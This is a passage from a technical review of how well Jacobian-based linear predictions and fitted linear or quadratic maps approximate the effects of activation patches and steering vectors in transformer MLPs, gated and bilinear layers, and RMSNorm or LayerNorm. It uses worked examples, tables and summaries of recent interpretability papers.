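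One second-order term is the gate's curvature multiplied by v. Another comes from multiplying two quantities that both change, so it would remain even if the gate were linear.

Let g = 0, v = 3 and dg = dv = 0.5. The linear prediction from the Jacobian is 0.75. The two second-order terms add 0.19 and 0.125, which brings the quadratic prediction to 1.06. The true change is 1.09, so the linear prediction is 31% too low and the quadratic prediction is only 2.5% too low. If v falls by 0.5 instead, the two second-order terms have opposite signs. The true change is then 0.78, close to the linear prediction of 0.75, and the quadratic prediction of 0.81 is slightly worse.

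This differs from a plain MLP in several ways:

- The curvature has no fixed upper limit, because it grows with v.
- A strongly positive gate doesn't make the unit linear. SiLU'' is close to zero there, but SiLU' is close to 1, so the term dg·dv remains at full strength. Only a strongly negative gate makes the unit nearly flat.
- For long steps the relative error keeps growing. A plain GELU neuron starting at zero never has an error above 100% of the predicted change. With g = 0, v = 3 and dg = dv = 5, the gated unit's error is 430% of the predicted change.
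- Zeroing the layer's input is harder to predict. For a gated unit with a positive gate and no biases, the Jacobian predicts between 2 and 2.28 times the true effect, compared with at most 1.28 times for a plain SiLU neuron with positive z.

In the random layer with GELU gates and a random 10% step, the second-order term is about 9% of the linear prediction, compared with 7% for the plain version. The product term accounts for about 69% of the gated layer's squared second-order norm.

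The product term also depends on the angle θ between a unit's gate weights and value weights. If both have norm 1, the largest value of dg·dv for a step of length 1 is (1 + cos θ)/2, which is 0.5 for perpendicular weights and 1 for parallel ones. Parallel weights also make dg·dv positive for every step, so the term does not average to zero over random directions. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) found that the alignment between gate and value weights in SwiGLU layers rose steadily throughout training. If that holds for models in general, training makes gated units more quadratic along the directions of their weights.

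Models may benefit from this curvature. *Transformers trained on proteins can learn to attend to Euclidean distance* (2025) proves that SwiGLU(x) + SwiGLU(−x) = x² when the gate and the value both equal x. Two gated units can therefore compute an exact square, whose Jacobian is zero at x = 0. *Divine Benevolence is an x²* (2026) compares how well plain and gated MLPs with P parameters can fit a smooth function of one variable. A plain MLP can match the accuracy of a piecewise linear curve, with a loss that falls as 1/P², while a gated MLP can match that of a piecewise quadratic curve, with a loss that falls as 1/P³.

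*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) avoids the gate's nonlinearity by freezing the gate: it holds SiLU(g) at its value for one input and differentiates only through v. The resulting matrix reproduces the layer's output exactly at that input, so it can split the output into contributions from parts of the input. But it leaves out the Jacobian's SiLU'(g)·v·dg term. In the example with g = 0, the frozen gate is zero, so the matrix predicts no change, while the true change is 1.09. With g = 2 and the same v, dg and dv, the matrix predicts 31% of the true change, compared with 90% for the Jacobian.

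### Bilinear layers

Removing SiLU from the gate leaves a bilinear layer, in which each hidden unit is the product of two linear functions. The second-order expansion is then exact. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, write each readout of such a layer as xᵀQx, with a symmetric matrix Q that depends only on the weights. Q has perpendicular eigenvectors qᵢ with eigenvalues λᵢ, so

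readout = Σᵢ λᵢ(qᵢ·x)²

linear prediction for a step d = 2 Σᵢ λᵢ(qᵢ·x)(qᵢ·d)

linearization error = Σᵢ λᵢ(qᵢ·d)²

The error doesn't depend on x, so a given step has the same absolute error at every input. Biases change the linear prediction but not the error. A researcher could compute a steering vector's error once from the weights, and it would apply to every prompt, at least at the output of that layer.

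Pearce and colleagues found that a few eigenvectors often explain much of a readout. They trained sparse autoencoders (networks that decompose activations into many features, with only a few active at a time) on the MLP activations of small bilinear language models. For most output features, an approximation using just two eigenvectors had a correlation above 0.75 with the feature's true activation on inputs where the feature was active. A step orthogonal to the main eigenvectors of such a feature causes little second-order error in it.

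A Jacobian can miss the effect of adding two features together, as one of their circuits shows. In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, an output feature for "not good" turns on when the input contains both a negation feature and a negative-sentiment feature. The two features interact strongly with each other but hardly at all with themselves, so the output feature works much like an AND gate. The Jacobian correctly predicts the effect of adding one feature when the other is already present. If neither is present, it predicts almost no effect from adding both, because the whole effect is second-order.

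Bilinear layers are a research architecture, although Pearce and colleagues report that they match SwiGLU's loss for equal training time and do only slightly worse for equal data. Some units in ordinary gated models also behave like bilinear ones. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces the massive activations in Llama 2 7B, which are extreme values in a few channels of the residual stream for a few tokens, to one or two early MLPs. For those tokens, SiLU acts almost as the identity, and the gate and value weights of the responsible units are nearly parallel. Each affected channel therefore receives approximately λ(q·x)², where q is a dominant eigenvector shared by all of these channels.

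The MLP's input in this model has 4,096 dimensions and, before a learned rescaling, a norm of 64. A typical input has a component of about 1 along q. A step of length 6.4 in a random direction adds about 0.1 to this component, so the channel changes by 0.21λ, close to the predicted 0.20λ. A step of the same length along q raises the component from 1 to 7.4, so the channel changes by 53.8λ, more than four times the predicted 12.8λ. When the input is fully aligned with q, the component is 64 and the channel's value is about 4,096 times its value for a typical input. Massive activations are an extreme case, but they show how much the error can vary with direction for the same relative step size.

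### The Jacobian against the best linear fit

For large changes, a matrix fitted to the layer's outputs over many inputs may predict better than the Jacobian. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, derive this least-squares fit for Gaussian inputs. They use Stein's lemma, by which the covariance of s(z) with any input coordinate equals the covariance of z with that coordinate times the average slope of s. The fitted matrix for a plain MLP is therefore

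W_out diag(E[s'(z)]) W_in

where E is the average over inputs. This is the Jacobian's formula with each neuron's local slope replaced by its average slope. If a GELU neuron's pre-activation has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average slope is Φ(a) + φ(a)μ/(1 + σ²)^(3/2), with a = μ/√(1 + σ²). For μ = 0 it is exactly 0.5, whatever the spread.

The table compares the two for a GELU neuron that is currently at z = 1 and whose pre-activations average zero over all inputs.

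| Step u | True change | Jacobian (slope 1.083) | Fit (slope 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −0.107 | −0.108 | −0.050 |
| −1 | −0.841 | −1.083 | −0.500 |
| −2 | −1.000 | −2.167 | −1.000 |
| −3 | −0.887 | −3.250 | −1.500 |
| +3 | 3.159 | 3.250 | 1.500 |

For short steps, the Jacobian is far more accurate than the fit. For long downward steps, the fit is more accurate because the neuron crosses zero and enters the flat region. The Jacobian remains more accurate for long upward steps, so the fit's advantage over long steps holds only on average. This average advantage applies to steps that end at another typical input, and gives little information about a steering vector that pushes the activation outside the usual range.

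In the random GELU layer, we can calculate how well the Jacobian and the fit predict, on average, the change in output between two typical inputs of equal norm. If the inputs are unrelated, the Jacobian's mean squared error is 71% of the mean squared true change, and the fit's is 28%. If their cosine similarity is 0.9, the Jacobian's error is under 10% and the fit's is 44%. The two errors are equal at a similarity of about 0.5, which corresponds to a relative step of about t = 1. So in this idealized layer, the Jacobian is the better linear map for most patches between similar prompts, but the fit is better for replacing an activation with one from an unrelated text.

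### How well fits reproduce trained MLPs

*How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) fits the best linear map to each MLP in three small models and measures R², the share of the output's variance that the map explains on held-out text. The models are GPT-2 and Pythia-160m, which use GELU, and llama-160m, which uses SwiGLU.

| Layer | GPT-2 | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
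| 0 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The activation function doesn't determine these values, since the two GELU models have very different profiles. The profiles barely changed when Whipp replaced Wikipedia text with a novel or a book of mathematical puzzles. The differences may come from where the pre-activations lie, though Whipp didn't test this. For a GELU neuron with standard normal pre-activations, the best linear fit explains 72% of the variance. If their mean is −1 instead of 0, the best linear fit explains only 25%, because the neuron is then nearly flat for most inputs and rises steeply for a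 few.

A high R² can also come from a single direction. In layer 2 of GPT-2, the fit explains 99.6% of the total variance, but the median output coordinate has an R² of 0.16, because one output direction has most of the variance and is almost perfectly linear. In layer 0 of Pythia-160m, the total R² is 0.92 and the median is 0.89, so that layer is approximately linear in most directions.

Whipp also tested two layers of TinyLlama-1.1B, a larger SwiGLU model, and found an R² of only 0.04 to 0.07. The median output coordinate had a negative R², meaning that the linear fit predicted it less accurately than its mean would. The true best linear fit can't do worse than the mean, so part of the low R² must come from estimating the fit on a limited sample. Whipp treats the result as evidence only of the direction of the effect.

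In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) replaced one MLP at a time with its best linear fit and measured how much the model's perplexity rose. The increase ranged from 0.4% to 3.7% across all 36 layers of GPT-2 Large. In Pythia-2.8B, it ranged from 1.9% in a middle layer to 513% in the first. A small increase in perplexity doesn't imply a close fit. Whipp found that a linear replacement for layer 0 of llama-160m, with an R² of 0.96, raised perplexity by 76 points, while one for layer 0 of GPT-2, with an R² of 0.79, raised it by only 2.6 points.

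The increase in loss also varies widely across tokens. In layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, Balogh found a median increase of 0.003 per token and a 95th percentile of 0.45. Knowing the token doesn't help predict which positions need the nonlinearity. Each token's average increase on one set of Wikipedia articles had a correlation of only 0.04 with its average on another.

Averaging over many neurons reduces the relative error of a linear approximation only if the neurons' linear contributions reinforce each other and their errors don't. In the random layer, both largely cancel, so the ratio of the error to the linear contribution stays at 7% however many neurons the layer has. Balogh suggests that MLPs look linear because GELU is nearly linear except near zero and because the remaining small errors average out over thousands of neurons. Some trained layers may meet the condition for averaging to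 help, but Balogh didn't measure whether they do.

Adding a quadratic term to a linear fit can improve it considerably. Belrose and Rigg trained a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons to recognize handwritten digits, and fitted linear and quadratic functions to it throughout training. The linear fit's unexplained variance rose sharply between about 500 and 4,000 training steps, but the quadratic fit still explained over 95% of the variance at the end. Similarly, for a single ReLU neuron with standard normal input, the best linear fit explains 73% of the variance and the best quadratic fit explains 97%.

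These fitted quadratics differ from the second-order Taylor term. A ReLU network has zero curvature at almost every input, so its second-order Taylor term is zero even where the fitted quadratic works well. The fit captures the change in slope across each hinge, while the Taylor term describes only the immediate surroundings of one input.

The evidence on quadratic fits is less encouraging for transformers. Whipp added a quadratic term of rank 16 to each best linear fit, which raised R² by less than 0.01 in the median layer and by 0.13 at most. Whipp concludes that a simple product of input features doesn't explain what the linear fits miss. But in these models, a layer's full second-order term contains a separate rank-one matrix for each of its 3,072 neurons. A term of rank 16 can capture them only if a few directions dominate, as in the MLPs that create Llama 2's massive activations. The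 small gains therefore rule out a simple quadratic structure in most of these layers, but they don't show how much a full quadratic fit would explain.

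## How normalization before the MLP limits a large step

The steps so far were measured at the input to the MLP's first matrix, but a patch or steering vector usually changes the residual stream, which current models normalize before it enters the MLP. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) writes the MLP's output as MLP(Norm(h)), where h is the residual stream, and notes that RMSNorm has usually replaced the older LayerNorm. Both are nonlinear because they divide a vector by a measure of its size. A linear prediction for a step in h would therefore be wrong even if the MLP were linear.

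### RMSNorm, LayerNorm and their Jacobians

RMSNorm, from *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), divides h by the root mean square of its n entries and multiplies each entry by a learned gain g:

x = g ⊗ h / r, where r = √(‖h‖²/n + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. If we ignore it and set the gains to one, x always has norm √n, which is 64 in a model of width 4,096, so the MLP receives only the direction of h.

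*Terminal Velocity Matching* (2025) works out the Jacobian entry by entry. In matrix form, with ĥ = h/‖h‖ and the gains set to one, it is

(I − ĥĥᵀ) / r

Dividing by r rescales the step. The matrix I − ĥĥᵀ removes the part of the step along h, since changing h's length doesn't change its direction. The full Jacobian from the residual stream to the MLP's output is then J diag(g)(I − ĥĥᵀ)/r, where J is the MLP's Jacobian at x.

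LayerNorm subtracts the mean of h's entries, divides by their standard deviation, applies the gains, and adds a learned bias. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean or add a bias (*Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, 2025). If C is the matrix that subtracts the mean, c = Ch, ĉ = c/‖c‖ and σ is the standard deviation, LayerNorm's Jacobian is (I − ĉĉᵀ)C/σ. This Jacobian is zero along c and along the direction in which all entries rise by the same amount. Along the second direction, the prediction of no change is exact at any step size because subtracting the mean is linear. The results below apply to LayerNorm if we first subtract the mean from both h and the step.

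### Steps at right angles to the activation

Let d be perpendicular to h, with relative step t = ‖d‖/‖h‖. The new vector h + d is longer than h by a factor of √(1 + t²), and the normalization divides that factor out again. The linear prediction keeps the old scale, so the vector it predicts points in exactly the right direction but is too long by the same factor. With all lengths as multiples of √n, the predicted change has length t and the error has length √(1 + t²) − 1. Relative to the prediction, the error is

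(√(1 + t²) − 1) / t

which is about t/2 for small steps.

| Relative step t | Angle turned | Predicted change | True change | Error as a share of the predicted change | Error as a share of the true change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6° | 0.10 | 0.10 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 27° | 0.50 | 0.46 | 24% | 26% |
| 1 | 45° | 1.00 | 0.77 | 41% | 54% |
| 3 | 72° | 3.00 | 1.17 | 72% | 185% |
| 10 | 84° | 10.00 | 1.34 | 90% | 674% |

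Solving for t gives a linear range of t = 2e/(1 − e²) at tolerance e, or about 0.20 when e is 10%. Unlike the MLP's own linear range, this range is the same for every direction perpendicular to h.

For small steps, nearly all of the error lies along h. Normalization fixes the activation's total length, so adding the step shrinks everything that was already there. This affects even neurons that don't respond to the step itself. For example, if a GELU neuron has no bias, a pre-activation of 3 and weights perpendicular to d, the Jacobian predicts no change in its output. But at t = 1 its pre-activation falls to 3/√2 = 2.12, and its output falls from 3.00 to 2.09. GELU is nearly linear around 3, so almost all of this error comes from the normalization.

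Learned gains g change the size of the error. For small steps, the error becomes t/2 times the ratio ‖g ⊗ ĥ‖/‖g ⊗ d̂‖, where d̂ is the direction of d. If the gains are small in the channels where h is largest, the error is smaller than the values in the table.

### Steps along the activation, and patches

If d is parallel to h, the Jacobian predicts no change in the normalized vector x. This is correct for a step of any length in the direction of h, and for a step in the opposite direction that stops before h reaches zero. A step past zero flips the normalized vector from x to −x, a change of twice its norm, but the Jacobian still predicts no change. If the step sets the whole residual stream exactly to zero, the constant ε makes the normalized vector zero, so the MLP loses its entire input and the Jacobian predicts none of that change.

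Most interventions have components both along h and perpendicular to it. The component along h changes how far the perpendicular component turns the vector. For instance, a step that halves h and adds a perpendicular component half as long as the original h turns the vector by 45°, as if t were 1. The Jacobian underestimates the perpendicular change here, predicting 0.5 when the true value is 0.71.

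Patching often replaces one residual-stream vector with another of similar norm. If the norms are equal and the cosine similarity is s, a linear approximation of the normalization predicts a change of √(1 − s²), with an error of 1 − s. The error is 23% of the predicted change at a similarity of 0.9 and 58% at 0.5. The MLP then introduces its own error.

### What happens as the step grows

As the step d grows, h + d points more and more along d, so the normalized vector approaches √n d̂. The MLP's output therefore approaches the constant f(√n d̂), which depends on the direction of the step but not on the starting activation h. The linear approximation predicts a change that keeps growing in proportion to the length of d, so its error approaches 100% of the predicted change and grows without limit relative to the true change.

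With RMSNorm placed in front of the random GELU layer from the previous section, the output change soon levels off as the step grows. For a random direction, the Jacobian predicts an output change of norm 86 at t = 1 and 864 at t = 10. The true changes are 63 and 102, and the change stays below about 106 for any step length. Without the normalization, the true change at t = 10 would be about 890, because a GELU neuron's output grows almost linearly once its input is far above zero.

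Normalization also limits each neuron's pre-activation. In a model of width 4,096 with gains of one, a neuron with weights of norm 1 and no bias cannot have a pre-activation above 64. Learned gains change this limit. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* proves that the normalized vector always lies on an ellipsoid, so the MLP's input stays bounded however much the residual stream changes.

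Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove a similar limit for the whole model. They add αv to the residual stream at every token. All later layers receive normalized vectors, so their combined response stays bounded as αv grows. After the final normalization, the logits approach those of the direction v alone (or −v if α is negative), whatever the prompt. Normalization may also weaken the effect of vectors of ordinary size. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that a steering vector trained at layer 24 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B worked better when inserted just after the next layer's input normalization than before it.

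### The norm of the residual stream at different depths

The error depends on the relative step, so the same vector causes a smaller error where the residual stream has a larger norm. In many models the norm grows with depth. The post *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* measured growth of about 4.5% per layer in GPT-2 XL between layers 5 and 41, or nearly fivefold in total. A perpendicular vector that is a relative step of 1 at layer 5 would be a relative step of about 0.2 at layer 41, and the normalization error would fall from 41% to 10% of the predicted change.

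The growth in norm varies between models. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base and only 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B over the layers analysed. According to the post, the norm falls over part of the depth in some EleutherAI models. For a perpendicular step with gains of one, the normalization error is the same at every layer if the relative step is held fixed instead of the vector's length.

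The norm can differ just as much between tokens. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, found that the first token's norm in GPT-2 Medium jumps from about 500 to 3,600 at layer 3. The first token's norm is typically close to ten times that of other tokens, so adding the same steering vector at every position moves the first token roughly a tenth as far, relative to its norm, as it moves the others.

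A large component that stays fixed makes the normalization nearly linear for everything else. *Activation-Adjacent Layer Normalization* (2026) proves this for a construction that extends a vector h with two coordinates containing the constants M and −M, adjusted so that the mean stays zero. With suitable weights after it, LayerNorm then computes a linear function of h multiplied by

(1 + (‖h‖² + s²/2)/(2M²))^(−1/2)

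where s is the sum of h's entries. This is the factor 1/√(1 + t²) again, with t now the size of the varying part relative to the fixed part, so the error shrinks as 1/M². Tokens with massive activations should be close to this case, as long as an intervention leaves the massive channels alone.

### Freezing the scale

Researchers often avoid the nonlinearity by recording r at the original input and treating it as a constant, which makes RMSNorm a fixed linear map. For LayerNorm, freezing the denominator is enough because subtracting the mean is already linear. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in a diffusion model, therefore still recomputes the mean.

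*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) points out that treating the standard deviation as a constant doesn't change the computed result at the input where it was recorded. This lets a researcher split the normalized vector exactly into contributions from earlier layers. After an intervention, however, the model rescales its activations with a new standard deviation, and a calculation that uses the recorded value leaves out the effect of that change.

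How well a frozen scale predicts the real model depends on the step. *AtP* (2024), a paper on estimating patching effects from gradients, compares it with the full Jacobian for a toy model that consists only of a normalization. The frozen prediction's error is the relative change in the vector's norm. Three cases show the difference:

- For a perpendicular step, the two methods make the same prediction and have the same error.
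- For a patch between two vectors of equal norm, the frozen prediction is exact, while the full Jacobian has the error of 1 − s given above.
- For a step that makes h 20% longer without turning it, the full Jacobian is exact, while the frozen prediction is 20% too long.

*AtP* concludes that freezing helps when the original and new vectors have a cosine similarity below 0.5, unless the new vector's component along the original exceeds the original's length. The formulas give another exception, since freezing increases the error when the new vector points the opposite way and is more than three times as long as the original. For small patches, *AtP* predicts that freezing generally won't help.

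Another reason to freeze the scale is that ablating one component usually lowers the norm, so the normalization amplifies all the others. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that ordinary gradients include this compensation and so understate the ablated component's importance. Freezing the scale isolates the component's direct contribution, which differs from the effect of removing it.

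One can also freeze the scale in the forward pass itself and compare the result with an ordinary run. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) did this in GPT-2 small, where backup heads contribute more after a researcher ablates the heads they back up. With every LayerNorm denominator fixed at its original value, the backup heads kept 81% of this increase, and the other 19% depended on the change in scale.

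### How much of the error comes from normalization

For a random step of t = 0.1 in the random GELU layer, the MLP's own second-order term has a norm of 0.58, and the normalization adds a term of norm 0.49. The two terms are nearly orthogonal, so their sum has a norm of 0.72, and the error rises from 7% to 8% of the predicted change. In a trained layer, the result would depend on the gains and on where the pre-activations lie.

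Baroni and colleagues measured the effect of the final normalization in GPT-2 Small, after which there is only a linear map to the logits. They estimated an attention head's contribution to a logit with direct logit attribution, which keeps the normalization scale at its recorded value. They then compared this estimate with the true change when they subtracted the head's output and normalized again. The average error was 49% of the average true effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). The error was exactly zero in a version of the model they fine-tuned with a constant in place of every LayerNorm's denominator, and 58% in a control model with ordinary fine-tuning.

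A small step can produce an error this large. Suppose a head adds 0.1 to a logit and the rest of the residual stream adds 10. If the head's output is perpendicular to the rest and a tenth as long as the whole stream, removing it lowers the scale by 0.5%, which raises the rest's contribution by 0.05. The logit then falls by 0.05, instead of the 0.1 predicted with the scale frozen. Baroni and colleagues scored the logit of the correct token. The same rescaling would matter less in a logit difference to which the rest of the stream contributes little.

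Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Small did not make gradient-based estimates of the effects of patching the residual stream more accurate than in a fine-tuned control. Baroni and colleagues compared these estimates with the true effects before every layer, using 480 prompts in which the model has to complete a sentence with the right name. They conclude that the errors probably come from other nonlinearities. However, fine-tuning may have changed how nonlinear the remaining layers are, so the result doesn't show exactly how much of the error comes from normalization in the original model.

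In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) linearize whole transformer blocks, including their normalizations, and divide the resulting errors by a typical activation norm at each layer. Their reported errors therefore combine the errors from normalization, attention and the MLP.

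## Measured error against step size in single transformer layers

Few researchers have compared the predictions of a layer's Jacobian with the layer's true output at several step sizes. Patrawala and colleagues made the most direct comparison, using the Llama 3.1 8B Jacobians from their eigenvalue analysis. Each Jacobian covers a whole layer, so the error comes from the combined nonlinearities of normalization, attention and the gated MLP.

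### Error along the previous layer's contribution

Let a be the vector that one layer adds to a token's residual stream, and let b(Δ) be the vector that the next layer adds after a researcher moves its input by Δ. Patrawala and colleagues set Δ = αa, so α = 0.1 makes the first layer's contribution 10% larger and α = −0.5 halves it. They define the error as

‖b(Δ) − b(0) − JΔ‖ / ‖b(Δ) − b(0)‖

The paper measures the linearization error as a share of the true change in the second layer's contribution, for 46 randomly chosen Jacobians and α from −0.5 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1. It reports a consistent error of about 5% for |α| below 0.1 and describes the Jacobian as a good approximation over the whole range.

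The grid has no points between 0 and ±0.1, and the ratio is undefined at α = 0, so the 5% figure effectively describes α = ±0.1. If the quadratic term dominates the error, the relative error grows in proportion to the step, which would give about 10% at ±0.2 and 25% at ±0.5. Whether the Jacobian is accurate enough at the ends of the range depends on the tolerance.

These steps are also smaller than α suggests, because a is only one layer's contribution to the residual stream. If a is a quarter as long as the stream, α = 0.1 is a relative step of t = 0.025, and α = 0.5 is t = 0.125. The random GELU layer with normalization from the previous section has an error of about 8% at t = 0.1, and so about 2% at t = 0.025. The Llama layers would then have about two and a half times the random layer's error at the same relative step. The errors would be equal only if a were about 60% as long as the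 stream. A larger error in Llama would not be surprising, since its layers include attention and gated units, and a is a direction the model uses.

All 46 Jacobians come from cases in which the second layer's contribution partly reverses the first's (cosine similarity below −0.1). In these cases, the second layer responds strongly to *a*. In the other cases, the eigenvalues for the main directions of *a* are clustered around zero, so the second layer barely responds. The true change is then small, so the same absolute error would be a larger fraction of it.

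The 5% error is relative to the second layer's contribution, not to the residual stream after it. Including the step made the relative error smaller in the two-neuron example, but it makes the error larger when a layer cancels most of the step. If the layer's response removes 90% of a step, a 5% error in that response is 4.5% of the original step but up to 45% of what remains. The Jacobian can therefore predict a layer's response accurately but poorly predict how much of an intervention reaches later layers.

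### Larger steps in the same direction

Patrawala and colleagues also varied α from −1 to 1 and measured the cosine similarity between a and b(αa), without using the Jacobian. As α rises, the second layer opposes a more strongly, and the cosine falls almost linearly in all layers where the reversal occurs. At α = −1, which removes a entirely, the cosine becomes positive, most clearly in early layers, because the second layer adds back some of what is missing. The researchers connect this with self-repair, in which later components compensate for a removed one, but warn that extreme values of α put the model in states it never reaches in normal use.

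A near-linear cosine is only weak evidence that the layer itself is linear, because the cosine also depends on the length of b. Suppose a layer is perfectly linear, b(0) has length 1 and a cosine of −0.2 with a, and each unit of α adds −0.3 to b along the direction of a. The cosine then behaves as follows:

| α | Cosine between a and b(αa) |
|---|---|
| −1 | +0.10 |
| 0 | −0.20 |
| 1 | −0.45 |
| 2 | −0.63 |
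| 3 | −0.75 |

This linear layer gives a nearly straight curve between −1 and 1, a positive cosine when a is absent, and a curve that flattens at large α. The positive cosine and the flattening can therefore both occur without any curvature in the layer.

In Llama, with a few exceptions, the opposing response starts to weaken at large α rather than just flattening. In their appendix, Patrawala and colleagues report this at α > 2, when the contribution is more than three times its original size, but in their discussion section they report it once the contribution has more than doubled. They suggest that the correction saturates. Normalization would produce such a limit once a dominates the residual stream. A better test of linearity would use the component of b(αa) − b(0) along a, which is exactly proportional to α in a linear layer.

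### Jacobians at different activations of the same layer

A linear layer has the same Jacobian at every activation. Skifstad and colleagues wanted to compute each layer's Jacobian once, at the mean activation over a set of prompts, and reuse it while the model generates text, so they tested how close real layers are to linear.

Reusing a Jacobian in this way is harder than using it where it was computed. If the actual activation is z and the Jacobian comes from the mean activation m, the error for a step d is

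(J(z) − J(m)) d + the usual linearization error at z

The first term shrinks only in proportion to d, so the relative error does not go to zero as the step shrinks. For example, a GELU neuron has slope 0.5 at z = 0 and 1.083 at z = 1. If a prediction uses the slope at z = 0 for a neuron at z = 1, it misses 54% of the true change, however small the step.

For Gemma-2-2B, Skifstad and colleagues computed 50 Jacobians per layer, each at the last token of a prompt, and compared every pair. They scored how closely the matrices' dominant output directions aligned on a scale from 0 to 1, giving more weight to directions the matrices stretched more. For prompts about unrelated concepts, the score was about 0.8 in early and late layers and lower in between. For prompts about a single concept, it varied less across layers and was around 0.5 in the intermediate layers. Qwen-2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-1B and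 Llama-3-8B gave similar results. Jacobians aligned more closely within one kind of prompt, such as code, than between code and Japanese text or adversarial prompts.

These scores don't convert into prediction errors, because they compare only the output directions of two Jacobians, not the input directions that produce them. Two matrices with the same output direction but perpendicular input directions would score 1, although a step that has a large effect under one would have no effect under the other. Doubling every entry of one matrix also leaves the score unchanged. A score of 0.8 can therefore occur alongside large errors. Lower scores are more informative, because a score of 0.5 means that the dominant output directions or their relative strengths differ considerably between inputs.

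Skifstad and colleagues also derive a bound on how linearization error accumulates over layers. They assume that each layer's error for a deviation δ from the reference activation is at most ½L‖δ‖², where L is a constant for that layer. Later layers carry this error forward through their linear maps and add their own errors. If the reference is a mean activation, every layer adds another error, because a nonlinear layer doesn't generally map the mean of its inputs to the mean of its outputs.

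L was estimated by running prompts through the model, computing 2‖error‖/‖δ‖² at each layer and taking the largest value. The resulting bound held at every layer of Gemma-2-2B in ten test runs. It became looser for adversarial prompts and for Japanese prompts steered toward a code reference, because the linearization error increased.

But the test provides little evidence about the size of the error after an ordinary patch. A feedback controller was active in every run and pushed the activation back toward the reference at every layer, which kept δ small. L was also taken from the largest observed error, so the bound is likely to hold in similar runs whether that error is large or small.

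### A Jacobian that needed scaling up

An earlier paper, *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023), used much larger steps. It tested whether one matrix could map a subject to a related fact, such as "Miles Davis" to "trumpet". The matrix maps the subject's activation at an intermediate layer to the final activation from which the model predicts the next word, so it spans many layers. They averaged the Jacobian and the constant offset over eight examples of a relation and applied the result to new subjects. Each prediction therefore covers a step from one subject to another, comparable to a full patch.

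In GPT-J, this map gave the same top prediction as the model for over 60% of subjects in almost half of the 47 relations. It did poorly on some other relations, such as the one between a company and its CEO. Matching the top prediction is a lenient test, since a predicted vector can be far from the true one and still produce the same top word.

The map also predicted changes that were too small, so Hernandez and colleagues multiplied its matrix by a constant β greater than 1, set once for each model. They point out that layer normalization doesn't pass on changes in the scale of its input, so a Jacobian can predict the direction of a change well but get its size wrong.

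The normalization formulas show when this makes the prediction too small. If a patch replaces a vector with another of equal norm and cosine similarity s, the normalized vector moves by √(2 − 2s), but the Jacobian predicts only √(1 − s²). The correction needed is

β = √(2/(1 + s))

This value is 1.03 at a similarity of 0.9 and 1.15 at 0.5. It can't exceed 1.41 unless the similarity is negative, so for one normalization and similar norms, any larger β would need another cause. Averaging could be one, since parts of the Jacobian that differ between examples partly cancel in the mean. Neurons with almost no slope for the original subject may also become active for the new one. For perpendicular steps, normalization instead makes the prediction too large, so a β fitted to swaps between subjects shouldn't be reused for steering vectors.

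For a Jacobian W taken at a single subject activation s₀, the original map is exact at s₀. Scaling W by β without changing the offset introduces an error of (β − 1)Ws₀ there. The scaled map is better for large steps because it gives up the exactness at s₀ that defines a Jacobian prediction.

### An MLP between sparse features

In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) studied the MLPs in the Pythia models separately from attention, which the studies above all include. They trained one sparse autoencoder on an MLP's inputs and another on its outputs, with a penalty that pushes most entries of the Jacobian between the two sets of features toward zero. On each token, 32 features are active in each autoencoder, so at most 1,024 entries of this Jacobian can be nonzero.

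They describe the function from input features to output features as mostly linear, and conclude that the Jacobian is a good guide to which input features affect which output features. A zero derivative on its own rules out an effect only for very small input changes, but if the function is nearly linear, a zero derivative also rules out a substantial effect for larger ones.

The result covers only some steps and outputs. The function maps the autoencoder's reconstruction of the MLP's input to the output features, so the measured error excludes anything the features leave out. The features were also trained partly to have a sparse Jacobian, and a steering vector or patch need not move the input along them. Even if the function is nearly linear in each feature separately, changing two features together can have a large second-order effect, as with the "not good" feature that Pearce and colleagues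 found.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report how the Jacobian's error changes with step size for an MLP alone in a trained transformer. Balogh isolated the MLP but tested least-squares fits, not Jacobians.

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* tests accuracy at a single input. Its frozen-gate matrices, which also freeze the model's other nonlinear parts, reproduce the outputs of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models to about one millionth of the output's standard deviation, while the ordinary Jacobian does not. But this test checks whether the matrix times the input equals the output, so it doesn't measure how well the matrix predicts the change in output when the input moves. For an MLP behind RMSNorm, the ordinary Jacobian times the residual stream is zero, yet the Jacobian still accurately predicts the effect of small steps perpendicular to the residual stream.

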